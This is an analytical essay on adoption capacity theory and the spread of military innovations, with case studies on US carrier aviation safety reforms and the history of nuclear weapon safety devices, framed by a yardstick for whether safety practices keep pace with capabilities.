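# Which organizations can absorb advanced AI, and whether safety practices keep up

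## Adoption capacity theory and how to tell whether safety lags

Adoption capacity theory is a political science account of why some new ways of fighting spread quickly among the world's armed forces while others hardly spread at all. Michael Horowitz, then at the University of Pennsylvania, set it out in a 2010 book. The theory centers on the difference between owning a technology and fielding it, which means putting it into regular operational use. The nineteenth-century French navy had plenty of new technology but gained little from it. *Power and Arms* (Larsen, 2018), a thesis that follows Horowitz's book closely, recounts that between 1850 and 1880 France was the first to develop shell guns and the first to deploy a steam-powered warship, an ironclad, a mechanically powered submarine and a steel-hulled warship. Britain still kept its lead at sea. Disagreements over organization prevented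 the French from working the new ships into their naval strategy.

Horowitz wrote about who gets a new capability, when, and what they gain from it. But a navy that masters a new kind of ship also has to learn how to prevent fires on it, and a company that deploys an AI system has to learn how to keep it from doing damage. Horowitz's theory does not provide a way to measure whether that learning spreads as fast as the capability.

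### The theory

Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that a state needs both the money to buy or build the technology for a new way of fighting and an organization that can change its recruiting, training and operations to suit. He studies "major military innovations", which he defines, according to the *Book Review* in the Yale Review of International Studies, as major changes in the conduct of war, relevant to leading militaries, that aim to turn capabilities into power more efficiently. A new machine does not qualify by itself, so when Horowitz returned to the theory in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), he did not yet count any use of AI as a military innovation.

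Each innovation has a demonstration point, the moment when a first mover's action makes its full potential reasonably clear to everyone else. For the atomic bomb this was Hiroshima. The demonstration point may come after the first use. In *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* (2010), an article on terrorist groups, Horowitz chooses Hezbollah's early attacks in Lebanon as the demonstration point for suicide bombing, including the October 1983 bombing of the US Marine barracks in Beirut, though he acknowledges that Hezbollah was not technically the first to use the tactic. After the demonstration point, other states have to respond. They can try to adopt both the technology and the organizational practice that make up the innovation, or look for a way to counter it. They can also use diplomacy, by siding with the first mover, joining a likely adopter against the first mover, or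 becoming neutral.

How an organization responds to a new technology depends partly on *financial intensity*, the resources that adoption takes. Horowitz judges it by the cost of each unit and by whether the underlying technology is civilian or purely military. Financial intensity is low for a cheap item with a civilian market, high for an expensive item that only armed forces want, and medium for the mixed combinations. A low unit cost also makes a technology easier to experiment with. Larsen gives the example of the rifle, which existed for some two hundred years before industrial production made it cheap enough to appear regularly on battlefields. At one to two billion dollars each, B-2 bombers are too expensive for any air force to experiment with in the same way. The two halves of the theory are therefore not quite independent, because a low price also helps an organization learn.

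*Organizational capital* is the harder idea. Horowitz describes it as a "virtual stockpile of change assets", meaning the non-technical side of military strength, which consists of doctrine, education, training and the ability to change them. He breaks it into three determinants and codes each from a different kind of evidence.

One factor is how broadly an organization defines its core task, which Horowitz calls critical task focus and codes from internal documents. An organization that defines itself by a goal can change its methods more easily than one that has come to treat a method as the goal. The US Marines describe their purpose more broadly than the US Army does, so by this measure they should adapt more easily. Horowitz's bad example is the Vietnam-era Army, whose commitment to overwhelming firepower led it to measure success in body counts and made counterinsurgency hard to take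 up.

The next indicator is spending on experimentation, which Horowitz codes from budgets. General research spending is a poorer indicator, because an organization can use that money to improve what it already does well.

The last determinant is organizational age. Horowitz borrows it from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that organizations become more rigid as they grow older and their members acquire positions to defend. Horowitz measures a military's age from the state's last regime change or last defeat in a major war, reasoning that such a shock resets the organization's age. Terrorist groups rarely survive defeat, so he measures their age from their founding, with no resets.

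Two innovations that the Royal Navy faced around 1900 show how these demands can differ within one organization. The all-big-gun battleship, beginning with HMS *Dreadnought*, required gunnery officers to learn the mathematics of trajectories and crews to learn engines instead of sails. This took a lot of retraining, but the navy still saw its job as winning gun battles between large ships. Submarines and torpedoes threatened that view. Admiral John Fisher tried and failed to move the navy toward a defense that relied on flotillas of smaller craft.

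Horowitz decides how much organizational capital an innovation demands by looking at how much the first mover had. He can then place the innovation on a grid. The version below follows Larsen's reproduction of the table in Horowitz's book.

| | Low organizational demands | High organizational demands |
|---|---|---|
| **Low financial intensity** | Chemical weapons: fast spread, smaller first-mover advantage, brief effect on the balance of power | Suicide terrorism: medium spread, fairly large first-mover advantage, a threat to existing powers |
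| **High financial intensity** | Nuclear weapons: medium spread, fairly small first-mover advantage except in extreme cases, tends to reinforce existing powers | Carrier warfare: slow spread, larger first-mover advantage, long and disruptive effect on the balance of power |

Three of the book's four case studies (carriers, nuclear weapons and suicide terrorism) are in corners of this grid. The fourth, the battleship, is in the middle because its demands are medium on both counts. The book uses chemical weapons only to illustrate the remaining corner, where Horowitz expects the fastest spread, so no case study supports that prediction.

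When money is the main obstacle to adopting a military innovation, rich states can pay for it and stay on top. If the obstacle is instead organizational, rivals can buy or copy the hardware and still be years from using it well, so the first mover keeps its advantage for longer. Wealth offers no special protection in this case, and rich states may be worse placed than others because they have the most invested in the old way of fighting. Leading powers should therefore worry about innovations that are cheap but require a lot of organizational change.

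A state's success in adopting an innovation depends on whether its money and organizational capital meet the innovation's requirements. A state can have a strategic need and the money and still fail. Archduke Charles never fully carried through Napoleonic reforms in the Austrian army because mobilizing the population seemed to threaten the regime. Horowitz thinks major powers that lack the capacity are the most likely to misjudge their position, since they may try to adopt anyway to preserve their rank.

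### Two objections

Organizational capital began as an idea about firms, where it is what remains after subtracting a company's physical assets from its stock market value. That remainder includes everything intangible that makes the company work. The reviewer for YRIS worries that the military version is just as hard to pin down. If nobody can say exactly what organizational capital is, analysts may be tempted to infer from a navy's success that it had enough, then use that to explain the success, which would make the theory impossible to disprove.

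Horowitz saw the danger of hindsight, so in his article on terrorist groups he insists on measuring capacity from the period right before the innovation appears. Age is easy to measure this way because a researcher can calculate it from dates without knowing who succeeded. The breadth of the core task is much harder, because someone has to read documents and judge how broad a mission sounds, usually already knowing who succeeded. Horowitz has no systematic measure of task focus in the article, yet he uses it to help explain why the Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka took up suicide bombing and why Fatah, the leading Palestinian faction, held back for so long. Those explanations may be right, but he made them already knowing what each group did.

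The evidence for how much flexibility adoption requires has a similar weakness. Hezbollah dates from 1982 and carried out its first suicide attack that November. From this one case, Horowitz infers that the best organizational age for adopting the tactic is low. But a first mover may have had far more flexibility than it needed, and Larsen points out that the requirement may fall over time. I expect it to fall fastest where later adopters can learn from earlier ones.

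Another criticism is that the theory leaves out how much an actor wants the innovation. North Korea acquired nuclear weapons despite having one of the poorest economies in the world, while South Korea, which is much richer, gave up its program once it had American protection. The reviewer adds that states typically spend between 1 and 10 percent of national income on their armed forces, so a government that feels threatened can multiply its military budget several times over, which makes financial capacity partly a result of motive.

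Horowitz replies that threat can explain who tries to adopt an innovation but not who succeeds. He adds that threat is so hard to observe that scholars often infer it from adoption, which makes their theories also circular. Finally, he claims only that capacity is necessary, not that it is sufficient. This last reply is the best, but it means we can learn little from an actor that did not adopt until we know whether it wanted to.

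### The dispute over suicide bombing

Only a handful of states have ever been able to build aircraft carriers or nuclear weapons, but there are hundreds of terrorist groups, so suicide bombing is better suited to testing the theory statistically. In principle, it also separates organizational demands from financial ones. The hardware costs very little, but a group has to change how it recruits and trains, and it loses a member in each attack. Before its 1998 bombings of two American embassies in East Africa, Al Qaeda had money, weapons and committed followers, but its leaders still sent operatives to Hezbollah to acquire tacit knowledge, the know-how that people learn from one another and can never fully write down.

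If Horowitz is right, young groups should adopt suicide bombing more easily than established ones. The best-known groups of the 1970s fit this prediction. *The History and Future of Suicide Terrorism* (2008), an essay from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, compares the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA to successful firms stuck in their routines. Of the three, only the PLO adopted suicide bombing, through Fatah, and it took almost two decades to do so.

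For the statistical test, Horowitz started with 823 groups in a terrorism database and kept the 233 that had attacked more than once and killed at least one person. He then ran logistic regressions, which estimate how a variable changes the odds of an outcome. In the simplest model, the coefficient on organizational age is −0.066. Each additional year multiplies the odds of adoption by *e*<sup>−0.066</sup>, or about 0.94, so ten years cut the odds roughly in half. The coefficient shrinks to −0.048 when he controls for motives, geography and links to Al Qaeda, but remains statistically significant.

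The effect of age differs when Horowitz separates religious groups from the rest. Among religious groups, the estimated probability of adoption is between 50 and 60 percent for ages up to five, 27 percent at age fifteen and 15 percent at age twenty-two. Among other groups, it is at most 7.5 percent in the first five years, and its decline with age is not significant. He suggests that groups pass on the know-how through religious networks. The Tamil Tigers are an exception, since they lacked those religious ties but carried out 191 suicide attacks between 1981 and 2003, more than any other group. Horowitz notes that they were young when the tactic appeared and that some members had trained alongside groups in the Middle East and North Africa.

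All of this depends on what "age" means. Horowitz subtracts the year a group formed from 2006, regardless of how long the group lasted. A group of "age fifteen" therefore formed in 1991, but may not have operated for fifteen years.

In *The spread of military innovations* (2014), the political scientists Andrea and Mauro Gilli reanalyzed the case of suicide bombing and concluded that it fails to support adoption capacity theory. Horowitz replied in January 2015, and they answered him in *Authors’ Response to Michael C. Horowitz*. Much of their criticism concerns how Horowitz measured a group's age. His coding gives ages of 23 and 1 to two groups that each survived for a single year, one from 1983 and one from 2005, although neither had time to grow bureaucratic. The groups' founding dates are also clustered. Of the 41 groups in the data that adopted suicide bombing, 18 formed after the attacks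 of September 11, 2001. They may have adopted it because new groups are flexible, or the attacks and the war that followed may have given rise to groups that wanted to use this tactic from the outset. The age variable cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Gilli and Gilli also think size measures rigidity better than age does, since much of the business research Horowitz cites concerns large firms. They sorted groups into four size bands, from under a hundred members to over ten thousand. Size had either no effect on adoption or a positive one, and a positive effect is the opposite of what the theory implies.

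Gilli and Gilli's most damaging criticism concerns motive. Horowitz assumes that every group, facing possible extinction, had an interest in suicide attacks, so he in effect treats every group that never adopted them as unable to. Gilli and Gilli added a measure of incentive, the number of tanks and other armored vehicles per hundred soldiers in the army a group was fighting, reasoning that a group facing well-protected targets has more reason to turn to suicide attacks. With this variable included, the theory's key variable was not significant at the 5 percent level in seven of nine models.

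In his reply, which Gilli and Gilli quote at length, Horowitz argues that size is the wrong test of his theory. He writes that adoption depends on when a group formed relative to the tactic's debut, so groups formed before 1981 should be less likely to adopt it than later ones. He ran new models, including one that left out groups that had disappeared before 1987, when the tactic was still rare. He also criticizes the measure of incentive. Most suicide attacks hit stationary targets such as bases and police stations, so the number of tanks in an army may be a poor guide to how hard those targets are to reach, and the armor data stop in 2001, just before the tactic's busiest decade. Gilli and Gilli respond that they left out later data on purpose because governments raised military spending in reaction to suicide attacks. They add that about 77 percent of the attacks they examined hit security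 or political targets, which tend to be well guarded.

I don't think either side is entirely right, but Horowitz has the weaker case. A variable that misses significance in seven models could still have a real effect, especially with only 41 adopters and a rough proxy for motive. But his defense of the age measure changes what he is measuring. A group that existed from 1987 to 1997 saw several long suicide-attack campaigns it could copy, while one that existed from 1977 to 1987 saw very few such attacks. If the effect depends on when a group formed, the result may reflect exposure to the tactic rather than rigidity, the mechanism the theory proposes.

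In separate work on drones, Gilli and Gilli found that organizational obstacles do slow diffusion. But the best statistical evidence for adoption capacity theory fails, which leaves the theory as a source of good questions about particular cases: how much the innovation cost, how much the organization had to change, and what evidence of its capacity dates from before the outcome. One also has to ask whether the organization wanted the innovation in the first place.

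### Why accidents happen, and why some organizations have few

None of this work deals with accidents. Two schools of thought do, and they disagree.

The sociologist Charles Perrow set out normal accident theory in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, which grew out of the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that a technical system that is both complex and tightly coupled will sooner or later have a serious accident, however careful its staff. In a complex system, parts interact in ways that operators neither foresee nor immediately understand. In a tightly coupled one, a failure spreads to the next part before anyone can step in. Extra safety devices may not help, because each one adds complexity.

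High reliability theory came from Berkeley researchers, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, who in the 1980s began to study organizations that run hazardous operations with remarkably few accidents. They looked at air traffic control, a nuclear power plant and US Navy carriers. These organizations put safety first, had backups for people as well as equipment, trained constantly, and usually let whoever was closest to a problem make the decision. The researchers concluded that good organization can keep even very dangerous technology reliable, but only with continual effort.

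The disagreement affects how much one can conclude from the introduction of a safety practice. Perrow would expect some accidents to continue afterward. The Berkeley researchers would ask whether people follow the practice when they are tired and behind schedule. So the date a practice is introduced and the accident rate afterward are separate pieces of evidence.

Horowitz's reasoning also suggests that a safety device an organization can buy and install should spread more easily than a safety routine that changes who has authority over whom. He does not apply his reasoning to safety practices, and this extension is a guess that the historical cases can test.

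### A yardstick for safety

How fast a practice spreads depends on how long followers take to adopt it after the leader does. Technologies whose safety practices came late are easy to find, but they do not by themselves show that safety spreads more slowly than capability. The measure used for every case here is this reference's own, not taken from any of the works above.

Call the organization that fields a capability first the leader, and one that fields it later the follower. For each, take the year it fields the capability (*C*) and the year the matching safety practice comes into general use (*S*). The gap between them, *S* − *C*, is the exposed period, during which the organization has the capability without the practice. Safety spreads more slowly than capability when the follower trails the leader by longer in safety than in capability:

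*S*<sub>follower</sub> − *S*<sub>leader</sub> > *C*<sub>follower</sub> − *C*<sub>leader</sub>

Moving the terms around gives:

*S*<sub>follower</sub> − *C*<sub>follower</sub> > *S*<sub>leader</sub> − *C*<sub>leader</sub>

The second line means that the follower has the longer exposed period. The two statements are the same test, so we can compare exposed periods, which are often easier to establish from the historical record.

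In an example with invented dates, a leader fields a new kind of aircraft in 1950 but has no proper inspection routine in general use until 1980. A follower fields the same kind of aircraft in 1970 and has the routine by 1985. Safety comes late in both places, with exposed periods of 30 and 15 years. Yet the follower is 20 years behind in capability and only 5 years behind in safety, so safety spreads faster than the aircraft. This could easily happen in practice, since the follower can copy a routine that took the leader decades of crashes to work out. If the follower instead introduced the routine in 2005, its exposed period would be 35 years, and safety would have spread more slowly than the aircraft.

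One complication in real cases is partial coverage. An air force might introduce the routine at a tenth of its bases in 1962, at half of them by 1970 and everywhere by 1985, and a historian could defend more than one of those years as the date of "general use". It is sensible to give the dates of both first introduction and full coverage, and to apply the same standard to leader and follower. If the answer depends on which date one picks, the case does not settle the question.

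Organizations also abandon practices. Suppose the leader in the example drops its inspections in 1990 to save money and resumes them in 1996. This adds six exposed years to those before 1980, for a total of 36. Because the date of first adoption misses such later gaps, the comparison has to use each organization's total exposed years up to the same cutoff date.

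## Aircraft carriers: who mastered them and how flying from them became safer

Britain invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, when the Royal Navy was the best in the world at battleship warfare. As *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* recounts, the British first imagined carrier planes as spotters for the battleships. The American and Japanese navies used the carrier as a mobile airfield whose planes attacked the enemy directly. Japanese carriers struck Pearl Harbor in December 1941, and six months later American carrier planes sank four Japanese carriers at Midway.

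After the war, more navies acquired carriers than adopted this way of fighting. Horowitz finds that most navies never tried to copy the American carrier fleet. Some stopped competing or sided with the United States, and many bought submarines and anti-ship missiles to threaten carriers instead.

The Soviet Union put helicopter carriers to sea in 1967 and a ship with vertical-takeoff jets in 1975, but its first carrier for conventional fighters entered service only as the country was collapsing. The Soviets never had a carrier force like the American one. China started later, with a refurbished Soviet-built ship that began sea trials in August 2011 and entered service the next year. A second carrier, built in China, followed in 2019.

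### What a flight deck demands

The best description of what these navies were trying to learn comes from the Berkeley group behind high reliability theory. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) draws on long stays aboard American carriers. The researchers followed the *Carl Vinson* and the *Enterprise*, under four captains, through training off California and across the Pacific into the South China Sea. They interviewed sailors of all ranks and observed flight operations at full pace. Roberts also watched the first sea trials of the *Theodore Roosevelt*.

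Even parking the aircraft is hard. A carrier has barely enough room for its planes, and each one has to be where the crew can fuel it, arm it and get it to a catapult without moving too many others. Crews plan this on a scale model of the deck. One of the researchers tried it and jammed the model so badly that a real crew would have had to push a plane over the side.

Landing takes even more coordination. A hook on the plane catches one of several wires across the deck, and machinery below absorbs the pull. Sailors must set that machinery for the weight of each incoming plane. The wire can tear the hook out if the setting is too heavy, or let the plane roll off the end of the deck into the sea if it is too light. Four teams in separate compartments make the settings by hand, while as many as a dozen people around the ship listen in for anything that sounds wrong. In April 1987 the *Enterprise*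 took its 250,000th landing. Those landings had required about a million settings, and the ship had no record of losing a plane to a wrong one. Veterans estimate that the whole fleet had six or seven serious setting errors in twenty years.

The researchers found that rank mattered much less during flight operations than it did on paper, though they had expected such a ship to run on orders. Officers from different units argued out the next day's flying plan among themselves and rarely needed a superior to settle it. Even the most junior sailor on deck had a duty to stop all flying on seeing a danger, and nobody punished sailors for false alarms.

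A navy can buy the ship and the planes, but most of this knowledge is tacit. The manuals cover single tasks in detail but contain little about how to fit them together, and probably no one in the Navy knew every task. About half the officers left each year, and almost the entire crew changed within forty months. Long-serving petty officers who moved from ship to ship carried much of the know-how, and everyone else trained constantly. One of the researchers saw a new carrier leave the shipyard with the best equipment available and the support of the world's most experienced carrier navy, but its first crew could not arrange the deck effectively. When the Navy saved money by cutting two weeks from another ship's months of practice before a deployment, the risks to the crew visibly rose.

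The researchers were guests of a navy that was already good at operating carriers, and they had no struggling carrier to compare it with. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later book on this line of research, adds that the original studies looked at parts of larger organizations that did not necessarily resemble the whole. For example, the *Enterprise* ran onto Bishop Rock, off San Diego, while its deck crews were compiling their remarkable record. Rochlin and colleagues think an unusually demanding exercise may have been partly to blame, and Roberts suggests that the navigation bridge would have benefited from rules like the flight deck's.

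### How high to set the bar

Horowitz judges success in carrier warfare by what the American and Japanese fleets achieved, so he counts France and Britain as failures. This standard seems too strict, since both countries flew jets from carriers for decades, and Britain could not have retaken the Falkland Islands in 1982 without carriers. Rochlin and colleagues note that the French and British had a somewhat different style and different objectives. They consider American operations so unlike anyone else's that they can be judged only against the US Navy's own expectations.

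Such a high bar also makes it hard to tell whether organization or money is the obstacle. No other country has been able to pay for a fleet like the American one, so a navy could fall short without any organizational failing. It is more reasonable to say that France and Britain fielded a smaller version of the capability. The Soviet Union is then still good evidence for Horowitz, because it could afford very large military programs and did not manage this one. But that may be partly because Soviet leaders wanted carriers less than American leaders did.

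### The 776 aircraft of 1954

The US Navy fielded its first operational jet in 1947, and jets reached the fleet in numbers two years later. In 1954 the Navy and Marine Corps lost 776 aircraft and 535 aircrew, according to *The U.S. Navy’s Transition to Jets* (Rubel, 2010). People usually quote these figures for the period. A New York Times story of August 2011 used them to show how dangerous carrier operations are, according to a forum thread titled *Staggering losses of U.S. Navy & Marine men & planes in 1954*.

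The figure of 776 is credible as a count of aircraft lost. Rubel, a former naval aviator, took it from the Naval Safety Center's database, and it is consistent with the Navy's published figures for nearby years. The Naval Safety Center's *Aviation3750*, a 2006 magazine supplement, gives 574 aircraft lost and 406 people killed in 1956. But the 776 includes helicopters, trainers and patrol planes, many of which never went near a ship, so it does not measure carrier losses alone.

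Rubel's figures for single aircraft types need similar care. Of the 1,261 F-8 Crusader fighters built, 1,106 had accidents. Rubel writes as though all of those planes were destroyed, but an accident count can include planes that the Navy repaired and flew again.

Accident rates measure safety better than totals, because the Navy flew far more in some years than in others. The first official figures come from Naval Safety Command's *The History of the School of Aviation Safety*. Navy Times' *Navy safety boss grapples with 14 spike in aviation mishaps* (2015) covers the end of the twentieth century, and Naval Safety Command (2026) covers the latest decade.

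| Period | Major accidents per 100,000 flight hours | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 83.3 | Naval Safety Command |
| 1953 | 51.2 | Naval Safety Command |
| 1956 | 33.48 | Naval Safety Center |
| 1980–2000 | 2.55 | Navy Times |
| 1999–2003 | 1.89 | Naval Safety Command |
| Fiscal 2016–2025, Navy only, crewed aircraft | 1.00 | Naval Safety Command |

The definition of a major accident changed over time. The 1945 rate covers 13,201 accidents, but only 6,497 aircraft were beyond saving, so many of those accidents might not count as major under today's stricter definition. Halving the 1953 rate to allow for this would still leave a thirteenfold drop by 1999–2003.

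The table also shows that naval flying was already dangerous before jets. The rate was higher in 1945, when the fleet flew propeller planes in wartime, and Rubel judges that prewar naval flying was hardly safer than in the early jet years. Naval aviators had always accepted a great many deaths, but the Navy stopped accepting them in the 1950s.

### New equipment

On the older carriers, planes landed straight down the middle of the deck, toward parked planes, and a pilot who missed the wires could hit them. Jets made this worse because they landed faster and burned fuel too quickly to wait long for another try. Rubel quotes Gerald Miller, later a vice admiral, on a day in the Korean War when his staff tried to swap 64 jets between two carriers in bad weather. The jets ran short of fuel with no airfield ashore to take them, and the crews "broke up those planes in some numbers" getting them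 aboard. Miller remembered the admiral putting his head in his hands and shaking.

The British solved this problem by turning the landing area a few degrees to one side, so that a pilot who missed the wires could fly off over the water and come around again. They tried this angled deck aboard HMS *Triumph* early in 1952. American pilots tested a simulated version on the *Midway* that May, according to HistoryCentral's copy of the official chronology. Two years later, the Naval History and Heritage Command records, the U.S. Navy approved a program to fit angled decks to older carriers. In June 1954 it began operational tests of its steam catapult aboard the *Hancock*, with 254 launches that month. The steam catapult was also a British idea. The official history, *United States Naval Aviation 1910–1995*, calls it and the angled deck together the most significant advance in carrier operations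 since the Second World War.

Steam catapults also removed the danger from the high-pressure oil in the hydraulic catapults they replaced. *A Short History of U.S. Navy Accidents and Non-Combat Losses* (Cox, 2022) lists a hydraulic fire on the *Leyte* in 1953 that killed 37 people and a catapult explosion on the *Bennington* in 1954 that killed 103. Pilots also got a mirror landing system that showed them whether they were on the right path down. Before that, an officer on deck had signaled this to them with paddles.

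### New habits

In the early 1950s, naval aviators who had earned their wings were free to fly almost anything. Robert Dunn, a retired vice admiral who once commanded the Naval Safety Center, describes the attitude in the Pritzker Military Museum and Library's *Vice Admiral Robert Dunn transcript* as "show me how to start it and I'll fly it." Each squadron had its own procedures, which changed when a new commander took over. Maintenance could depend on what a senior mechanic had written in his pocket notebook.

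The Navy had a small safety office that few people outside it listened to. In 1951 the Navy moved it from the Pentagon to Norfolk, Virginia, and in 1953 James Flatley, a wartime fighter ace, took it over. That year a Marine transport plane flew into trees after takeoff in Florida, killing 40 midshipmen and five crew. The accident report did not satisfy Flatley, so he investigated further and sent the head of the Navy a 64-page letter on what was wrong with naval aviation safety. Dunn and Rubel both trace much of the later reform to this letter. The office grew into a full command in 1968.

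*RAG CVG-4 Formed* describes how the Navy used to break up a carrier's squadrons so thoroughly after each cruise that sometimes only one or two trained pilots remained for the next. Newcomers learned their planes at sea. In 1956 the fleet received six new types of high-performance jet, and accidents in them reached alarming levels. The Navy then set up replacement air groups, shore-based units that taught every pilot the same way to fly a given plane. Pilots took an instrument course, then classroom lessons and simulator sessions, before flying the aircraft.

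Dunn ranks this second only to the safety center among the changes that mattered. He says it began when an admiral learned that A-4 Skyhawk pilots landed with their speed brakes closed on the east coast and open on the west coast, and asked why. In the same years, the Navy stopped letting a Pentagon office where connections counted choose squadron commanders. By 1959 it also had a comprehensive maintenance program.

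In 1961, the Navy began the Naval Air Training and Operating Procedures Standardization program, or NATOPS, which gave each type of aircraft a single manual of procedures for the whole service. Pilots resisted it because they feared that fixed procedures would dull their ability to think in an emergency. Rubel adds that skill at improvising had been part of what made someone a good aviator. He estimates that the culture changed more than a decade after the technology did.

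### What made the difference

New equipment and new habits arrived in the same fifteen years, so the Navy's rates alone cannot separate their effects. Dunn points out in his Pritzker Military Museum and Library talk that most of the new equipment helped carrier flying, but about 80 percent of naval flying did not take place from carriers. The carrier equipment could explain the entire decline only if flying from land had been about as safe in 1953 as it was in 2000.

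The record of the US Air Force, which has no carriers, makes this very unlikely. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Plague of Accidents*, its accident rate was 44.22 in 1947, first fell below 10 in 1959, and fell below 2 in 1983. The Air Force therefore had a similar problem and a similar recovery without angled decks. Training and discipline, along with more reliable engines and instruments, probably explain much of the improvement in both services.

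The timing also rules out the NATOPS manuals as the only cause. The Navy's accident rate fell by about a third between 1953 and 1956, before the manuals or the replacement air groups existed. *Six Amazing Years* (Dunn, 2011) finds that the rate of major accidents fell by more than half from 1958 to 1963, and the manuals arrived halfway through that period.

Flying from carriers may also have become safer because new designs appeared less often. Rubel counts 22 Navy fighters that first flew between 1945 and 1959, and only five in the next 46 years. Fewer new planes meant fewer unfamiliar hazards, and safety offices did not cause that slowdown.

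The causes of accidents don't show whether training or equipment made flying safer. The Naval Safety Center attributes a fairly constant 80 percent of accidents to human error, while the overall rate fell from 33.48 per 100,000 hours in 1956 to 1.83 in 2006. Accidents from human error must therefore have fallen from about 27 to 1.5 per 100,000 hours. Better training could explain that drop, but so could better equipment, because an angled deck lets a pilot try again after a mistake that would once have been fatal.

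The evidence supports crediting the angled deck and the steam catapult with making the deck itself safer, because they removed dangers that no amount of training could have. Across naval aviation as a whole, training and procedure probably did more for safety, though how much more is a guess.

Carriers still had catastrophic fires after the main reforms. Cox lists three, on the *Oriskany* in 1966, the *Forrestal* in 1967 and the *Enterprise* in 1969, which killed 206 people in total. The fires would not have surprised Charles Perrow, the author of normal accident theory, because fuel, weapons and aircraft sit so close together on a flight deck. Flying accident rates are a poor measure of this danger.

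The improvement has also been uneven lately. Fiscal 2020 was the first year without an aviation death in either the Navy or the Marine Corps since records began in 1922, though the pandemic had cut flying hours by 10 percent (Robinson 2020, *Navy, Marine Corps reach 'Unprecedented Milestone'*). In fiscal 2025 the Navy had 11 major flight accidents, a rate of 1.46, which *U.S. Navy's Critical Flight Mishap Rate Highest In 11 Years* (Everstine 2025) describes as the worst in over a decade. Several of that year's naval aviation accidents happened on the carrier *Truman* during combat operations in the Red Sea (Task & Purpose, *Navy and Marine aviation accidents doubled amid Red Sea fight*). By late August 2026, the fiscal 2026 rate was 1.36. Both rates are still very low by the standards of the 1950s.

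### Whether followers got the practices with the ships

The US Navy tested Britain's angled deck within months and adopted it as policy within about two years. Safety routines took longer to spread from the US Air Force to the Navy, even though both services belonged to the same country. The Air Force was ahead in service-wide flight safety procedures, according to a Strategic Studies Quarterly review of Dunn's book. By Rubel's account, it had a safety directorate of 525 people when the Navy's first safety agency had 25. But after the two services' bitter budget fights in the late 1940s, naval aviators were reluctant to believe that any Air Force practice could suit them. The Navy's accident rate did not fall to the Air Force's level until 1988. Slow learning explains only part of that delay, because landing on ships is harder than landing on runways. Still, the comparison supports the guess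 that safety devices spread more easily than safety routines.

Jets reached the American fleet in numbers in 1949 and standardized procedures began in 1961, so the exposed period for the United States, the leader, lasted an estimated twelve years or more. To match that record, India, which commissioned its first carrier in 1961 and flew jets from it, would have needed common procedures across its squadrons by 1973. Russia, whose large carrier entered service around 1991, would have needed them by about 2003, and China by 2024. Twelve years is a generous allowance because all three could have copied American practice instead of inventing their own.

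It is unknown whether they met it, because the comparison does not include the date when standard procedures came into general use in any of these navies, or accident rates per flight hour that would show whether crews followed them. The same data are missing for Britain and France. Britain led the United States in deck equipment, including the angled deck. France has sent its carrier pilots to train with the US Navy, which is a likely way for tacit knowledge to spread, but this does not show how closely French deck crews follow American routines.

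In 1987, while the Soviet navy was fitting out a large carrier on the Black Sea, Rochlin and colleagues pointed out that the navy had no tradition of large carrier operations, a more rigid structure than the American navy and much less training on the job, especially for enlisted sailors. They predicted that it would need several rounds of practice, each lasting two or three years, to approach Western levels of flying, and that people would probably die along the way. The carrier, the *Admiral Kuznetsov*, lost two fighters in about three weeks off Syria in 2016, one of them after an arresting wire broke. Two crashes are too few to establish an accident rate, and American carriers have lost planes to broken wires too. By the yardstick, the carrier case is therefore undecided for every foreign navy that followed.

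## Nuclear weapons: how locks and safety devices spread

Nuclear weapons, like aircraft carriers, are expensive, but Horowitz rates their organizational demands as low. The US Army Air Forces dropped the atomic bombs of 1945 from B-29s, which it already flew, and did not have to redefine its mission. Ten states have built nuclear weapons, and all except South Africa still have them.

| State | First nuclear test |
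|---|---|
| United States | 1945 |
| Soviet Union | 1949 |
| Britain | 1952 |
| France | 1960 |
| China | 1964 |
| Israel | No acknowledged test; probably had weapons by 1967 |
| India | 1974, with weapons tests in 1998 |
| South Africa | No acknowledged test; built six bombs by 1989, then dismantled them |
| Pakistan | 1998, though it could probably build a bomb by the late 1980s |
| North Korea | 2006 |

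A test usually comes some time before fielding. France tested its first device in 1960 and put nuclear-armed bombers on duty in 1964.

As with North and South Korea, money alone does not explain which countries built nuclear weapons. China and Pakistan were also poor when they first tested a bomb, while West Germany and Japan could have paid for one but never built it.

Horowitz rates nuclear weapons as requiring little organizational change, but his rating covers only the ability to use them. Armed forces disliked the changes needed to prevent accidental or unauthorized detonations much more than those needed to use the weapons.

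### How the devices work

The first American bombs were usually kept in pieces. Crews stored the capsule of nuclear material separately and inserted it late, often in the air on the way to the target. Plummer and Greenwood, in *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices*, regard this as the safest possible arrangement, because there was no nuclear weapon until someone inserted the capsule. When a bomber carrying a bomb crashed near Albuquerque in 1950, a nuclear explosion was impossible because the capsule was not in the bomb.

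Fear of a surprise attack ended the practice of keeping the nuclear material separate from the weapon. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) dates the first "sealed-pit" weapons, which had the material built in, to 1957. Stevens spent three decades at Sandia, which designs the non-nuclear parts of American warheads. Around 1957, bombers also began to wait on the runway around the clock, fueled and loaded.

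A complete weapon needs some other way to stay inert. An *environmental sensing device* is a switch that keeps the arming circuit open until the weapon experiences conditions that normally occur only on the way to a target, such as the sustained acceleration of a rocket launch. A warhead that falls off a truck doesn't accelerate that way, so the circuit stays open. In January 1958 Air Force reviewers pointed out that anyone who understood the wiring of a new missile warhead could set it off on purpose, and they proposed to rely on guards. Stevens's colleague Bob Peurifoy wanted more than guards and had a sensing switch added. Kits to install it were ready by August 1959.

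But an accident can closely resemble an attack, and a safety device that senses a fall gives no protection when the bomb falls by accident. In January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two bombs fell from it. The parachute on one of them opened, as it would have over a target, and all but one of that bomb's safety mechanisms gave way.

Later designs therefore also require a sign of human intent. They enclose the parts needed for detonation in a barrier that keeps out stray electricity. Power can pass through the barrier only by way of two rugged switches called *stronglinks*. One responds to a long pattern of pulses that a person has to enter, and a wrong pulse typically locks it. The other responds to the right trajectory. Designers also add *weaklinks*, such as a capacitor that melts early in a fire, to disable the weapon before the barrier fails.

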